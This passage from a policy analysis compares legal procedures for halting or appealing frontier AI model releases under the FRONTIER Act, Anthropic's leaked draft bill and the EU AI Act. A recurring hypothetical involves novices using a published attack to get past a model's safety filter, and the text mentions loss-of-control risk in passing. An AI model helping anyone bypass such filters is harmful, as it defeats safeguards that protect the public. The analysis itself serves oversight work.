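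The weak point is the provisional order, which no court may review, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary has issued a final order. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no court will ever review whether the evidence supported it. The June suspension lasted 19 days, so a provisional order could have covered all of it. The bill also does not require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, although Congress must receive a copy within three days.

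On the other hand, the bill might have prevented the June suspension. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials used another law for that purpose, the restriction would be unenforceable and the developer could sue at once. But the developer would have to show that the officials acted because of such a risk. An official who gave no reasons, or claimed to be worried about foreign access in general, could argue that Section 8 didn't apply.

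#### Evaluators and outsiders

The bill would also require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a licensed outside evaluator. If the evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

For lesser dangers, the evaluator would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are good enough for the benefits of its models to outweigh the catastrophic risks. This assessment comes much closer than a compliance audit to the question behind a deployment decision. The company would have to reply within 14 days and say what it will change, and the evaluator would then give a signed opinion on the reply.

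A gap remains between these two levels. If an evaluator concluded that a model's risks outweigh its benefits but that no disaster is imminent, the Secretary couldn't use Section 8. The bill itself doesn't oblige the company to adopt the evaluator's recommendations either, though the department could require some corrections by regulation.

Nobody else can demand an order. Members of the public may report an incident to the department in confidence, but officials have to review only the reports that come from developers. The Secretary "may" issue an order but never has to, and courts seldom review an American agency's decision not to act. In practice, only a company that thinks an order is wrong can use the hearing and the appeals, not someone who thinks the Secretary should have stopped a model.

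### Anthropic's draft

Politico published a leaked copy of Anthropic's draft bill on October 16, 2026. The bill sets the same threshold of harm as the FRONTIER Act, but the Commerce Department couldn't issue an order itself. It would have to ask a judge of the district court in Washington to halt the model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The judge would therefore make the first-instance decision, with the department as one side in the case. The developer could carry on until the department had convinced the judge, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires the developer to stop and then convince a court that the Secretary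 acted unreasonably.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by the model itself; loss of control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control |
| Who has to prove the danger | The Secretary, at a hearing after the provisional order | The department, in court before any order |
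| Outside evaluators | Need a licence; must report imminent danger within 72 hours | Register and certify themselves; must report imminent danger within 72 hours |
| State laws | Overrides state duties on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Overrides much the same duties, and also state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risks |

Anthropic's draft would not license evaluators or give Commerce the power to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering companies the cheapest and least bothersome audits. He prefers the draft to the FRONTIER Act on some other points, such as evaluators' access to information, and calls it "pretty reasonable" overall but weaker than the Act.

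### Whether the draft makes models harder to stop

The strongest criticism of the draft came from Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, who argues that it would leave Americans less protected than existing law does. thezvi quotes his posts in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Under the draft, Commerce would have to show in detail why nothing short of blocking the model would prevent the catastrophe. The judge would then have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't mention the harm from leaving the model in use.

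The second complaint may be less serious than it looks. Before weighing the developer's losses, a judge must find an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, and is unlikely to ignore that risk afterward. But American judges normally weigh the harm on both sides before they grant an injunction. If a statute lists only one side, the developer's lawyers will argue that Congress left out the other deliberately.

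Calvin's point about the states is stronger. State courts can already order companies to stop dangerous conduct. Thezvi reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for a ban on further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. The states may lose, but if Anthropic's draft became law as written, a state court might no longer have the power to issue such an order. That would leave only the Commerce Department, which might not want to act.

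The FRONTIER Act leaves more room for this kind of lawsuit. It makes Section 8 exclusive only for federal officials and preserves state laws that apply to everyone. Its preemption clause is still a drawback. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the clause is meant to preempt, so a federal audit would replace Illinois's yearly one.

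Another criticism, which applies to both bills, is that the threshold for government action is too high. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government couldn't act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that AI-powered fraud wouldn't count at all. Baker Botts adds that the incidents the leading companies have disclosed so far have caused neither widespread deaths nor more than $1 billion in damage. Thezvi thinks the attack on Hugging Face wouldn't have triggered any action. That may go too far, because both bills depend on the risk of a catastrophe, not on damage already done, and a small incident could be good evidence that a larger one is close. But the department would have to prove that the larger incident is imminent, which it will often be unable to do after seeing only a small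 one.

Federal judges sometimes grant a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side. The main delay under Anthropic's draft would come earlier, while the department assembled a case detailed enough to win without the court deferring to its judgment. Thezvi points out that the department's only information from inside the company would probably come from an evaluator the company had picked. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary better evidence and initially require less of it.

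### Why a company might prefer a judge

Anthropic had reasons to distrust officials who could stop a model immediately. In February 2026 the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon and labelled it a "supply chain risk" to national security, the first time this had happened to an American AI company. On March 26 it won a preliminary victory against the label in a California federal court, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*. Security Boulevard's commentary *AI Governance by Terms of Service Is Not Governance at All* (2026) says the court was concerned about a lack of statutory authority, arbitrary action and missing procedural safeguards. The export-control order followed less than three months later.

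Bullock, who criticised the draft, accepts that someone who cares about safety might still want a weaker shutdown power if they expected a president to abuse it. The journalist Kelsey Piper reads the draft less kindly, concluding that Anthropic admits to doing something extremely dangerous but is terrified of an executive branch that could make it stop at short notice.

The California case supports Anthropic's worry more than its critics acknowledge. There, the company got a judge to look at the government's reasons within weeks. Under the FRONTIER Act, a hostile Secretary could shut down its best models for up to 45 days before any court could examine the evidence. If the order looked lawful and came in the week of a major launch, most of the damage would be done in that time. Still, the remedy for an abusive order is a quick review of that order, whereas Anthropic's draft protects the company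 by slowing down every order, including justified ones.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics a few days after the leak. Thezvi quotes his response at length:

- **On stopping models**, Cimino wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent dangers at work. He also thinks that the power needs a guard against abuse, and agrees that the bar mustn't be so high that nobody ever uses it.
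- **On state laws**, he promised to revise the draft so that states clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model.
- **On the trigger**, he explained that the figures come from California law and that it is "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".
- **On the summer's incidents**, he pointed out that the draft already lets a court halt internal use, which thezvi calls a big improvement over earlier rules.

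Cimino draws a comparison with workplace safety. Under Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the Labor Secretary asks a federal judge to stop work that could kill someone at any moment, much as Commerce would under Anthropic's draft. But if the Secretary arbitrarily refuses to go to court, a worker who might be hurt can sue to make the Secretary do it. The FRONTIER Act gives no such right to the people a model endangers. Adding one would fix the worst omission in the bill's appeals provisions.

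Thezvi rejects the comparison because a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to stop the model first and argue later, which he thinks happened with Fable 5 "in a terrible ad hoc fashion". He seems right that stopping the model should come first. A wrongful suspension costs the developer sales and angers its customers, but nobody can recall a pathogen made with a model's help.

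Cimino also said that the draft doesn't replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. Yet the leaked text, as CNA reports it, bars every agency except Commerce from suspending a model, and Commerce issued the June order. If Cimino's reading is right, the draft wouldn't protect Anthropic from another order like that one, but would make an order with publicly stated reasons harder to get.

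Anthropic had already published a better compromise. Its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) listed several ways to limit an agency's power to block models. One was to require the agency to sue for any remedy, but let it impose a provisional one in an emergency, which would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency could then stop a dangerous model immediately, and this would close the FRONTIER Act's gap because a judge would review every emergency order that lasted beyond that period. The leaked draft kept the lawsuit requirement and apparently dropped the emergency power.

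### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act has not advanced beyond referral to a House committee, and Anthropic's text is still a discussion draft that no member of Congress has introduced. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close* relays a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic put the bill on hold. Anthropic wanted public disclosure of risks and objected to giving Commerce a continuing power to seek injunctions.

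All bills from this Congress expire when the new one meets in January 2027. Democrats will then have at least 250 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs, but Trump opposes binding rules and could veto it. To override him, Democrats would need at least 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, including some form of "kill switch", might win that many Republican votes.

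Anthropic's position has also moved since the leak. On November 30, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the testing and auditing principle includes government authority to block models that fail independent safety tests. Under the speed limit, companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. That would give an outside body enough time to review an internal deployment before it began, which is hardly possible today.

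The clearest change is on state law. Amodei now wants any federal bill to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", as thezvi quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause carelessly, even when they have followed the federal rules. This is hard to reconcile with a draft that would stop states from suspending models. Thezvi agrees with him on both points but doubts that the tests and audits will have any force. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down isn't enough, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

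### The European Commission

The EU has a law in force, and under it the developer decides first. The AI Act requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to things such as public health and safety. Developers that follow the code of practice explain their decision in a model report. They don't need the European Commission's approval before a release, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. Its powers build on one another:

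1. **Ask for information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand documents and answers, and must say why it wants them.
2. **Evaluate the model (Article 92).** If the information isn't enough, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. **Require measures (Article 93).** The Commission can ask the developer to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if the evaluation raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
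4. **Impose a fine (Article 101).** A developer that breaks its duties, withholds information, refuses access or ignores a required measure can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under Article 93, the Commission "requests" measures, but a developer that doesn't comply can be fined. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the fine could reach €600 million. The Commission may also talk to the developer first and make any commitments it offers binding, which could settle many cases without a formal dispute.

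Article 94 of the EU AI Act gives developers the procedural rights that EU law already gives sellers of other regulated products. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. Before acting, it must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly reconsider the measure.

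Unlike the American bills, the EU's AI Act gives some outsiders a formal way to start the process. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that it thinks poses a concrete risk across the EU. Companies that build products on someone else's model can file a complaint that the developer has broken its duties. The Commission does not have to act on either, and members of the public have no such role. The Act may also not cover models that a company uses only internally, because most of these duties apply to models on the EU market.

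A developer can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's General Court within two months. The court can cancel the decision if the Commission lacked the power to make it, broke an essential procedural rule, misused its powers or made a legal error. The court also checks whether the evidence supports the Commission's conclusion. It can also change the amount of a fine, including by raising it. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

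LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that neither the Commission's guidelines nor the code of practice binds companies or courts, although together they are the best guide to the Act until a court rules on it. A developer could therefore lose an appeal despite following the code, or win one despite ignoring it.

These cases often take more than a year, and going to court doesn't suspend the decision. The court's president can suspend it if the company shows an urgent need, but a higher judge may reverse the suspension. In September 2023, for example, Amazon won a suspension of its duty under the Digital Services Act to publish an archive of its advertisements. The Court of Justice's vice-president cancelled the suspension six months later because the public interest in the law outweighed Amazon's interests. An AI developer asking to keep a model on sale despite a serious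 safety concern would probably find a suspension at least as hard to get.

### The five procedures side by side

The entry for Anthropic's draft assumes that the ordinary federal rules on injunctions would apply. Under those rules, a judge must give reasons and the losing side can appeal.

| Procedure | Who decides first | Reasons | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | The company; officials need not reach a formal decision | None published | Up to 30 days, with no published rule for what follows | None |
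| June 2026 suspension | Commerce Department | No public explanation | No published limit; it lasted 19 days | Mainly reconsideration inside the department |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Preliminary basis at first, then a full written finding | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Hearing in the department; federal courts in Washington after a final order |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | The judge's reasons for the order | Set by the judge | Federal court of appeals in Washington |
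| EU AI Act | The company on release; the Commission on measures and fines | The Commission must state its exact grounds | None for the Commission; two months for the company to sue | General Court, then the Court of Justice on points of law |

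## Setting the terms of an appeal

None of these five procedures allows people at risk from a model to appeal against its release. A legislator filling this gap would have to decide who may appeal, what the reviewer may examine, how far the reviewer should defer to the company, who loses if the evidence is unclear, and whether the model keeps running during the appeal. The same choices arise when a company appeals against a stop order, but the best answers often differ because a stop order is a public authority's decision against the company, while a release is the company's decision in its own favour.

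### Who may appeal

Any fair scheme lets the developer appeal against a government order, and the developer usually will, because it has money at stake. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the company sued on grounds that included free speech, due process and arbitrariness, according to Raul's *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* (2026). Raul signed a brief supporting Anthropic.

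Other businesses may want to appeal too. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued over the June suspension of Anthropic's models. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls, it reserved the right to reconsider. A short order can easily end before a court rules on it, so a scheme should let the reviewer rule on an expired order that officials could issue again.

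Finding someone to challenge an approval is harder. A minority of the board, say two directors, could have the right to send a release to an outside reviewer. Directors can already see the record, but they owe their duties mainly to the company, and executives who feared a referral might tell them less. Anthropic's trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, would be better placed to make referrals.

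**The outside evaluator** is more likely than any other outsider to recognize a wrong approval. The FRONTIER Act would help licensed evaluators by entitling them to unredacted materials and protecting them from nearly all lawsuits over a disaster involving a model they assessed. It would also require them to report within seven days if they conclude that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. But if the Commerce Secretary read the report and did nothing, the evaluator could not appeal.

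A public authority has a mandate and a budget, but the politicians who oversee it may not want it to challenge a large company. Giving several authorities the right to appeal reduces that risk. The FRONTIER Act already lets state attorneys general opt in to receive evaluators' reports and sue for penalties. Congress could also let them ask for a review of a release.

**The affected public** has the best moral claim to an appeal, but the least information. American federal courts hear only concrete disputes, so Congress couldn't simply let everyone sue, and even an evaluator might have no injury of her own to sue over. An administrative appeals board doesn't have that limit. Many American states fund an office that represents customers when a utility wants to raise its prices, and a similar office could bring appeals for people who will never know that a model endangers them. Individuals could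 petition the office and get a reasoned answer.

Giving an evaluator, a board minority and a public advocate the right to appeal would cover most cases, including internal deployments. Letting each citizen appeal separately would add many weak cases and probably few good ones.

### The record or new evidence

Limiting the reviewer to the record saves time. It also gives the company a reason to put its best evidence in the record before deciding, because it can't add more later.

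But the company wrote the record, so the reviewer also needs the power to order tests the company skipped, at least for the claims the approval depends on. Officials could use a similar power under the FRONTIER Act to require an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or check an evaluator's findings.

The two sides can have different rules on new evidence. Under a *Chenery* rule, the company would need a new decision before it could rely on new evidence. The challenger should be free to bring new evidence at any time, because she had no chance to put any in the file. This is less unfair to the company than it looks, because the company could still answer her evidence and had months to prepare its case before she knew there was one.

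New tests take time, and a developer may replace the model before they finish. The reviewer should test the version people are using, and the developer should keep the version it approved so that the reviewer can compare the two.

### How far to defer

Lawyers distinguish many standards of review, but three cover most of the range:

- In **fresh review**, the reviewer decides the question as if nobody had answered it before.
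- In **review for clear error**, she accepts the first answer unless the evidence leaves her firmly convinced that it was a mistake.
- In **review for arbitrariness**, she asks only whether the decision-maker considered the relevant evidence and reasoned from it sensibly, which is the *State Farm* test.

The choice of standard can decide a case. In an invented example, the approval of Model X rests on the claim that novices lack the skill to get past its filter. On fresh review, an official who doubted the claim could reject it. Under the clear-error standard she would probably have to accept it, because nobody has given novices a working attack and the evidence can't firmly convince her either way. Under the arbitrariness standard she might well send the decision back, because the company removed the wording of two attacks on the ground that others could copy them, which conflicts with its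 claim about novices. Arbitrariness usually sounds like the most lenient standard, but it would catch the mistake here, only because the company had to write down its reasons.

#### What Loper Bright changed

American courts reviewing an agency's decision apply different standards to questions of law, fact and policy. The Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision required them to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

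The ruling left a good deal in place:

- Courts still defer to agencies on policy, and on findings of fact in formal proceedings if substantial evidence supports them.
- Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to do what is "appropriate". The court then decides where the discretion ends and whether the agency used it rationally.
- An agency's reading of the law can still persuade a judge. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), that depends on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is.
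- Earlier rulings that relied on *Chevron* remain good law.

Scholars disagree about the third point. McGinnis and Pillari (2026) accept that judges may learn from an agency's view, but argue that the agency's expertise is no longer a valid reason to give that view extra weight. Jacobi and Mickel (2025), in *Skidmore in the Post-Loper Bright Era of Environmental Law*, think that *Skidmore* is now central to how courts review agencies' readings of statutes.

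Suppose the Commerce Secretary used the FRONTIER Act to suspend Model X because novices might be able to use it in an attack in two years, and called that risk "imminent". A court would decide for itself whether "imminent" covers a risk two years away. If the Secretary found that novices could do it today, the court would ask only whether the finding was arbitrary. Many disputes will fall between these two cases because they concern whether a loose term applies to particular facts. The Supreme Court conceded that its older cases of that kind were inconsistent.

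#### Why a company has earned less deference

*Loper Bright* gives a useful account of where deference comes from, though it concerns agencies and so doesn't determine how far anyone should defer to a developer. It quotes a 1936 case in which the courts treated an agency's findings of fact as final, provided the agency had held a fair hearing and acted on evidence. It also notes that judges respected officials' readings of the law partly because the officials were "masters of the subject".

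Expertise and neutrality are both reasons to defer to a decision on appeal. A developer that approves its own model has the expertise but isn't neutral, because it has money at stake and doesn't hear the other side.

A defender of deference could reply that expertise matters more on technical questions, and that a less expert reviewer will replace some right answers with wrong ones. That is a fair objection to fresh review of everything. The reviewer of Model X could treat its claims differently:

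- **Measurements.** The company reports that 7 of 60 novices succeeded with the filtered model. The reviewer can accept this unless someone finds a flaw, since another team could repeat the trial.
- **Predictions.** The claim that novices can't beat the filter should carry as much weight as the reasons for it, much as under *Skidmore*, and no more.
- **The balance of benefit and risk.** The reviewer should decide this afresh. The company has no special expertise in how much danger strangers should accept, and its own interest matters most here.

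A company could also earn more deference from the reviewer. If an outside evaluator had full access before the release and the company answered the evaluator's objections in writing, the reviewer might look only for clear error. Without those steps, the reviewer would reconsider the whole decision.

Officials don't automatically earn deference either. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, lists the jobs the bill would give one new office, from licensing evaluators to reviewing every incident report. If the office had too few people to do these jobs, a court would have less reason to trust its technical findings.

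### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin, as it often will be. In the trial of Model X, for example, the filtered model's effect could lie anywhere from about 9 percentage points worse than the internet alone to about 13 points better. Suppose the company's policy treats an advantage of 10 points as "substantially more help". The company would lose if it had to prove that the advantage is smaller than that, and the evaluator would lose if she had to prove that it is larger, because the range includes values on both sides of 10.

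Putting the burden on the company gives it a reason to run a better trial. If the success rates stayed the same, increasing each group from 60 novices to about 110 would bring the top of the range just below 10 points. The company can run that trial before release far more easily than anyone else can afterwards.

The company would have to prove only the claims it relied on, which answers the objection that nobody can prove a model safe in every respect. The challenger should first have to identify one of these claims and give a reason to doubt it, so that she can't force the company to defend all of them at once.

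Officials who stop a model should have to justify the decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary needs only "adequate evidence", which in federal contracting rules means enough information to support a reasonable belief. That test is sensible for an order lasting a few weeks, but it would be a poor one for an order that officials renew for years.

### Whether the model keeps running

A stay takes a model out of use if an evaluator is appealing against its release, and puts it back into use if a developer is appealing against a stop order.

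Stays often help the regulated company. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge paused enforcement of Colorado's law against AI discrimination until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's attempt to block it. xAI, the US Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general had jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines in the case, but the people the law was meant to protect were not part of that request.

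#### The four factors

The leading American case on stays concerns deportation. Jean Marc Nken, who said that Cameroon's government had persecuted him for joining protests, asked to remain in the United States while a court reviewed his case. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), which FindLaw reproduces, the Supreme Court told judges to consider:

1. whether the person asking for the stay has made a strong showing that he is likely to win
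2. whether he will suffer irreparable harm without a stay
3. whether a stay will substantially injure the other parties
4. where the public interest lies.

The first two factors matter most, and a mere possibility of winning or of irreparable harm isn't enough to satisfy them. The last two merge when the government is the opposing party. Even someone who faces irreparable harm has no right to a stay.

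A developer would find it hard to persuade a court to let it restart a suspended model before its appeal is decided. Courts usually treat lost sales as harm that money can repair later, although a company often can't recover them from the government. The judge would also have to weigh the danger that led officials to suspend the model.

An outsider who wants to stop a release is in a worse position. *Nken* distinguishes a stay, which suspends someone's authority to act, from an injunction, which is an order governing a person's conduct. A private company doesn't need anyone's authority to release a model, so a court has nothing to suspend, and the outsider would have to win an injunction. A statute could change this by making a release valid only while its approval stands. The outsider would also have to show early on that she is likely to win, while the company still holds most of the evidence.

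The second factor fits rare disasters badly. Suppose Model X has a 2% chance of helping someone do $10 billion of damage before the appeal ends, and suspending it would cost $50 million. The expected damage is $200 million, four times the cost of suspension. Yet a judge might see a 2% chance as a mere possibility and refuse to suspend the model. Justice Anthony Kennedy added in a separate opinion in *Nken* that a strong case on either of the first two factors doesn't excuse a weak one on the other.

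A statute should let the reviewer weigh the size of an irreversible harm together with its probability. It should also require evidence for that probability, such as a test result, because otherwise anyone could halt any model by describing a large enough catastrophe.

#### When a stay should be automatic

Before 1996, an appeal automatically suspended most deportations, because American courts couldn't review a deportation order once the person had left. Congress then allowed appeals from abroad and dropped the automatic stay. In *Nken*, the Supreme Court reasoned that people who won their appeals could now return.

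Publishing a model's weights is like deportation under the old law, because an appeal afterwards achieves almost nothing. An appeal should therefore suspend publication automatically. Hosting a model is closer to deportation under the new law, because the company can still withdraw the model. For hosted models, deciding within days whether to suspend the model seems better than suspending it automatically after every objection. Suspension could still be automatic if an evaluator with full access certified a serious danger.

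Congress has considered automatic stays that favor the regulated party. A July 2026 amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) would suspend the termination of a federal infrastructure certificate during a timely court challenge. If the FRONTIER Act had such a rule, a developer could restart a dangerous model just by suing.

A stay also works only if the company can switch the model off. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill introduced by Representative Ted Lieu, would require certain companies and other bodies to maintain the technical means for a shutdown.

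### What the reviewer can order

A reviewer who can only approve or cancel a release will probably approve too much, because cancelling is so drastic. She needs four options. For Model X, they might be:

| Remedy | What it would mean for Model X | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Uphold | The release continues | The disputed claim survives the review |
| Add conditions | Only vetted customers may use the model until the company completes 400 hours of attacks on the filter | A specific safeguard would remove most of the risk |
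| Remand | The company tests novices with a working attack and decides again | The evidence or reasoning has a gap |
| Cancel | The company withdraws the model | No safeguard that the company can offer is good enough |

A remand has to specify whether people may use the model while the company reconsiders its decision. American courts sometimes send a decision back to an agency but leave it in force while the agency corrects it. If the model is profitable, that approach would give the company a reason to delay. The reviewer could instead suspend the release during the remand, or set a date on which the release ends unless the company has made a new decision.

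Conditions could matter most for models that a company uses only internally. After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Under such rules, a reviewer could let research continue in a sealed environment instead of stopping it.

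The remedy also needs a penalty for breaking an order. Under the FRONTIER Act, that penalty could be up to $10 million per violation per day, which a company might treat as a business expense if the model earned more than that. The bill therefore also makes wilful violations a crime and requires courts to enforce an order without asking for proof of irreparable harm.

### Emergency orders

Sometimes it is unsafe to wait for a hearing. American constitutional law has long allowed officials to destroy rotten food before giving the owner a hearing. An order against a model could also come before a hearing, but it would need tighter limits than one issued afterwards. The official who issues it should give reasons the same day, and someone else should review it promptly. The order should expire within weeks and not be renewable on the same facts.

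The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders meet most of these conditions but not the last one, because the Secretary controls the hearing.

Every emergency procedure also needs a rule for missed deadlines. For reviews before release, De Mooy proposes allowing release by default, which carries the risk already described. But if the suspension continues by default, officials can keep a safe model off the market by doing nothing. A missed deadline could instead send the case to a judge, so that neither side gains from delay.

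### Secret evidence

Officials may have classified intelligence about what someone did with a model, and a company may have trade secrets or the wording of an attack that still works on other models. Some of this evidence can stay secret in a fair scheme, but there is much less reason to keep the rules secret.

De Mooy points out that the United States has for decades published export control thresholds, such as encryption key lengths, while keeping its assessment methods classified. By contrast, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the framework for reviewing frontier models was still unpublished in October 2026. A nonprofit watchdog has sued in federal court for information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

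The fairest rule for evidence is to show the other side all of it. The FRONTIER Act's hearing clause requires this, with no exception for classified material. But an official bound by this rule might leave out the best evidence or not issue an order at all.

British courts use special advocates in some national security cases. A lawyer with security clearance sees the secret material and argues for the person who isn't allowed to see it, but usually can't discuss it with that person afterwards. In 2009, the House of Lords ruled that people under anti-terrorism control orders must be told enough of the case against them to instruct the lawyer. The same minimum would suit a developer facing a stop order.

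An outside evaluator could play a similar role for the public, since she may already have seen the company's secrets. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators say whether a redaction is material to their conclusions. Someone must also settle disputes over redactions quickly. The FRONTIER Act would let federal and state attorneys general challenge a redaction in an evaluator's report, but officials would have 30 days to rule, and a fast appeal could be over by then.

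### Model X on three clocks

Suppose paying customers are already using Model X when an expert publishes a new way past its filter. An outside evaluator gives the attack to a group of novices, and many of them succeed, so she disputes the company's claim that novices lack the skill to get past the filter. The company fixes the gap and stands by its claim because it expects to fix the next one just as fast. The evaluator thinks novices will copy the next attack before the company notices it, and either of them could be right.

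Day 0 is the day she reaches her conclusion. The calculation uses these assumptions:

- **Voluntary review.** She has 30 days to send comments, starting on day 0. The company then decides what to do.
- **Agency-first order.** She finds an imminent catastrophic risk and tells the Commerce Department on day 3, the last day allowed. The Secretary issues a 45-day order at once and may follow it with a 90-day order.
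- **Court-first order.** She reports on day 3 here too. The department asks a judge for an order the same day, and the judge rules 20 days later.

Twenty days is only an assumption, but courts can move at about that speed. The U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 08-681* (2008), the docket for Nken's case, shows that the justices scheduled his request for a stay for discussion 18 days after he made it. They issued their full decision about five months later.

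An automatic stay here means that the evaluator's objection takes the model out of use on day 0 and keeps it out until the procedure ends. The last two columns give the delay if the company was right all along:

| Procedure | Days in use during the dispute, no automatic stay | Days in use, automatic stay | Days of needless delay, no automatic stay | Days of needless delay, automatic stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
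| Voluntary review | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Agency-first, 45-day order only | 3 | 0 | 45 | 48 |
| Agency-first, 45-day and 90-day orders | 3 | 0 | 135 | 138 |
| Court-first | 23 | 0 | 0 | 23 |

The agency-first delays are the longest possible without a renewal, since the Secretary could end an order early. The figures also make voluntary review look better than it is, because if the company was wrong and doesn't change its mind, customers will still be using the model after day 30.

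Without an automatic stay, the agency protects the public best if the approval was wrong and does the most damage to the company if it was right. Which matters more depends partly on how often evaluators are right. Compared with the court-first procedure, the 45-day order prevents 20 days of dangerous use if the approval was wrong but causes 45 days of delay if it was right. If evaluators are right half the time, the order is better when a day of dangerous use does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a day of delay. If they are right one time in ten, a day of dangerous use must do more than about 20 times as much harm.

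A court-first procedure with an automatic stay does better than an agency-first procedure without one. The model is in use for 0 days instead of 3, and the delay is 23 days instead of 45. The gain comes from stopping the model first and then getting a quick ruling. An agency could achieve much the same by issuing an emergency order that a judge had to confirm within about three weeks.

This ranking assumes that the department can go to court on the day it hears from the evaluator. Each day it spends preparing its case adds a day to the court-first figures. With 7 days of preparation, the court-first procedure without a stay leaves the model in use for 30 days, the same as the voluntary review. With more than 22 days, even the version with an automatic stay delays a safe model for longer than the 45-day agency order does. Preparation could well take that long under Anthropic's draft, which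 requires detailed proof. A scheme could end the stay unless the department files its case within, say, 10 days, which would cap the delay at 33 days.

People can copy published weights within three days, so only the procedures with an automatic stay would help, and only if the evaluator objected before publication.

### A checklist for a proposed scheme

1. Can anyone appeal against a release, or can only the developer appeal against a stop order?
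2. Does the person who can appeal learn of the decision and see the evidence in time?
3. Can the reviewer order new tests?
4. Does the reviewer decide afresh whether the benefits justify the risk?
5. Who loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question?
6. Is the model in use during the appeal, and can the company actually switch it off?
7. How soon does someone independent review an emergency order?
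8. Can the reviewer impose conditions, and does a remand suspend the release?
9. Can the affected side, or a lawyer acting for it, answer secret evidence?
10. What happens to the model if the reviewer misses a deadline?
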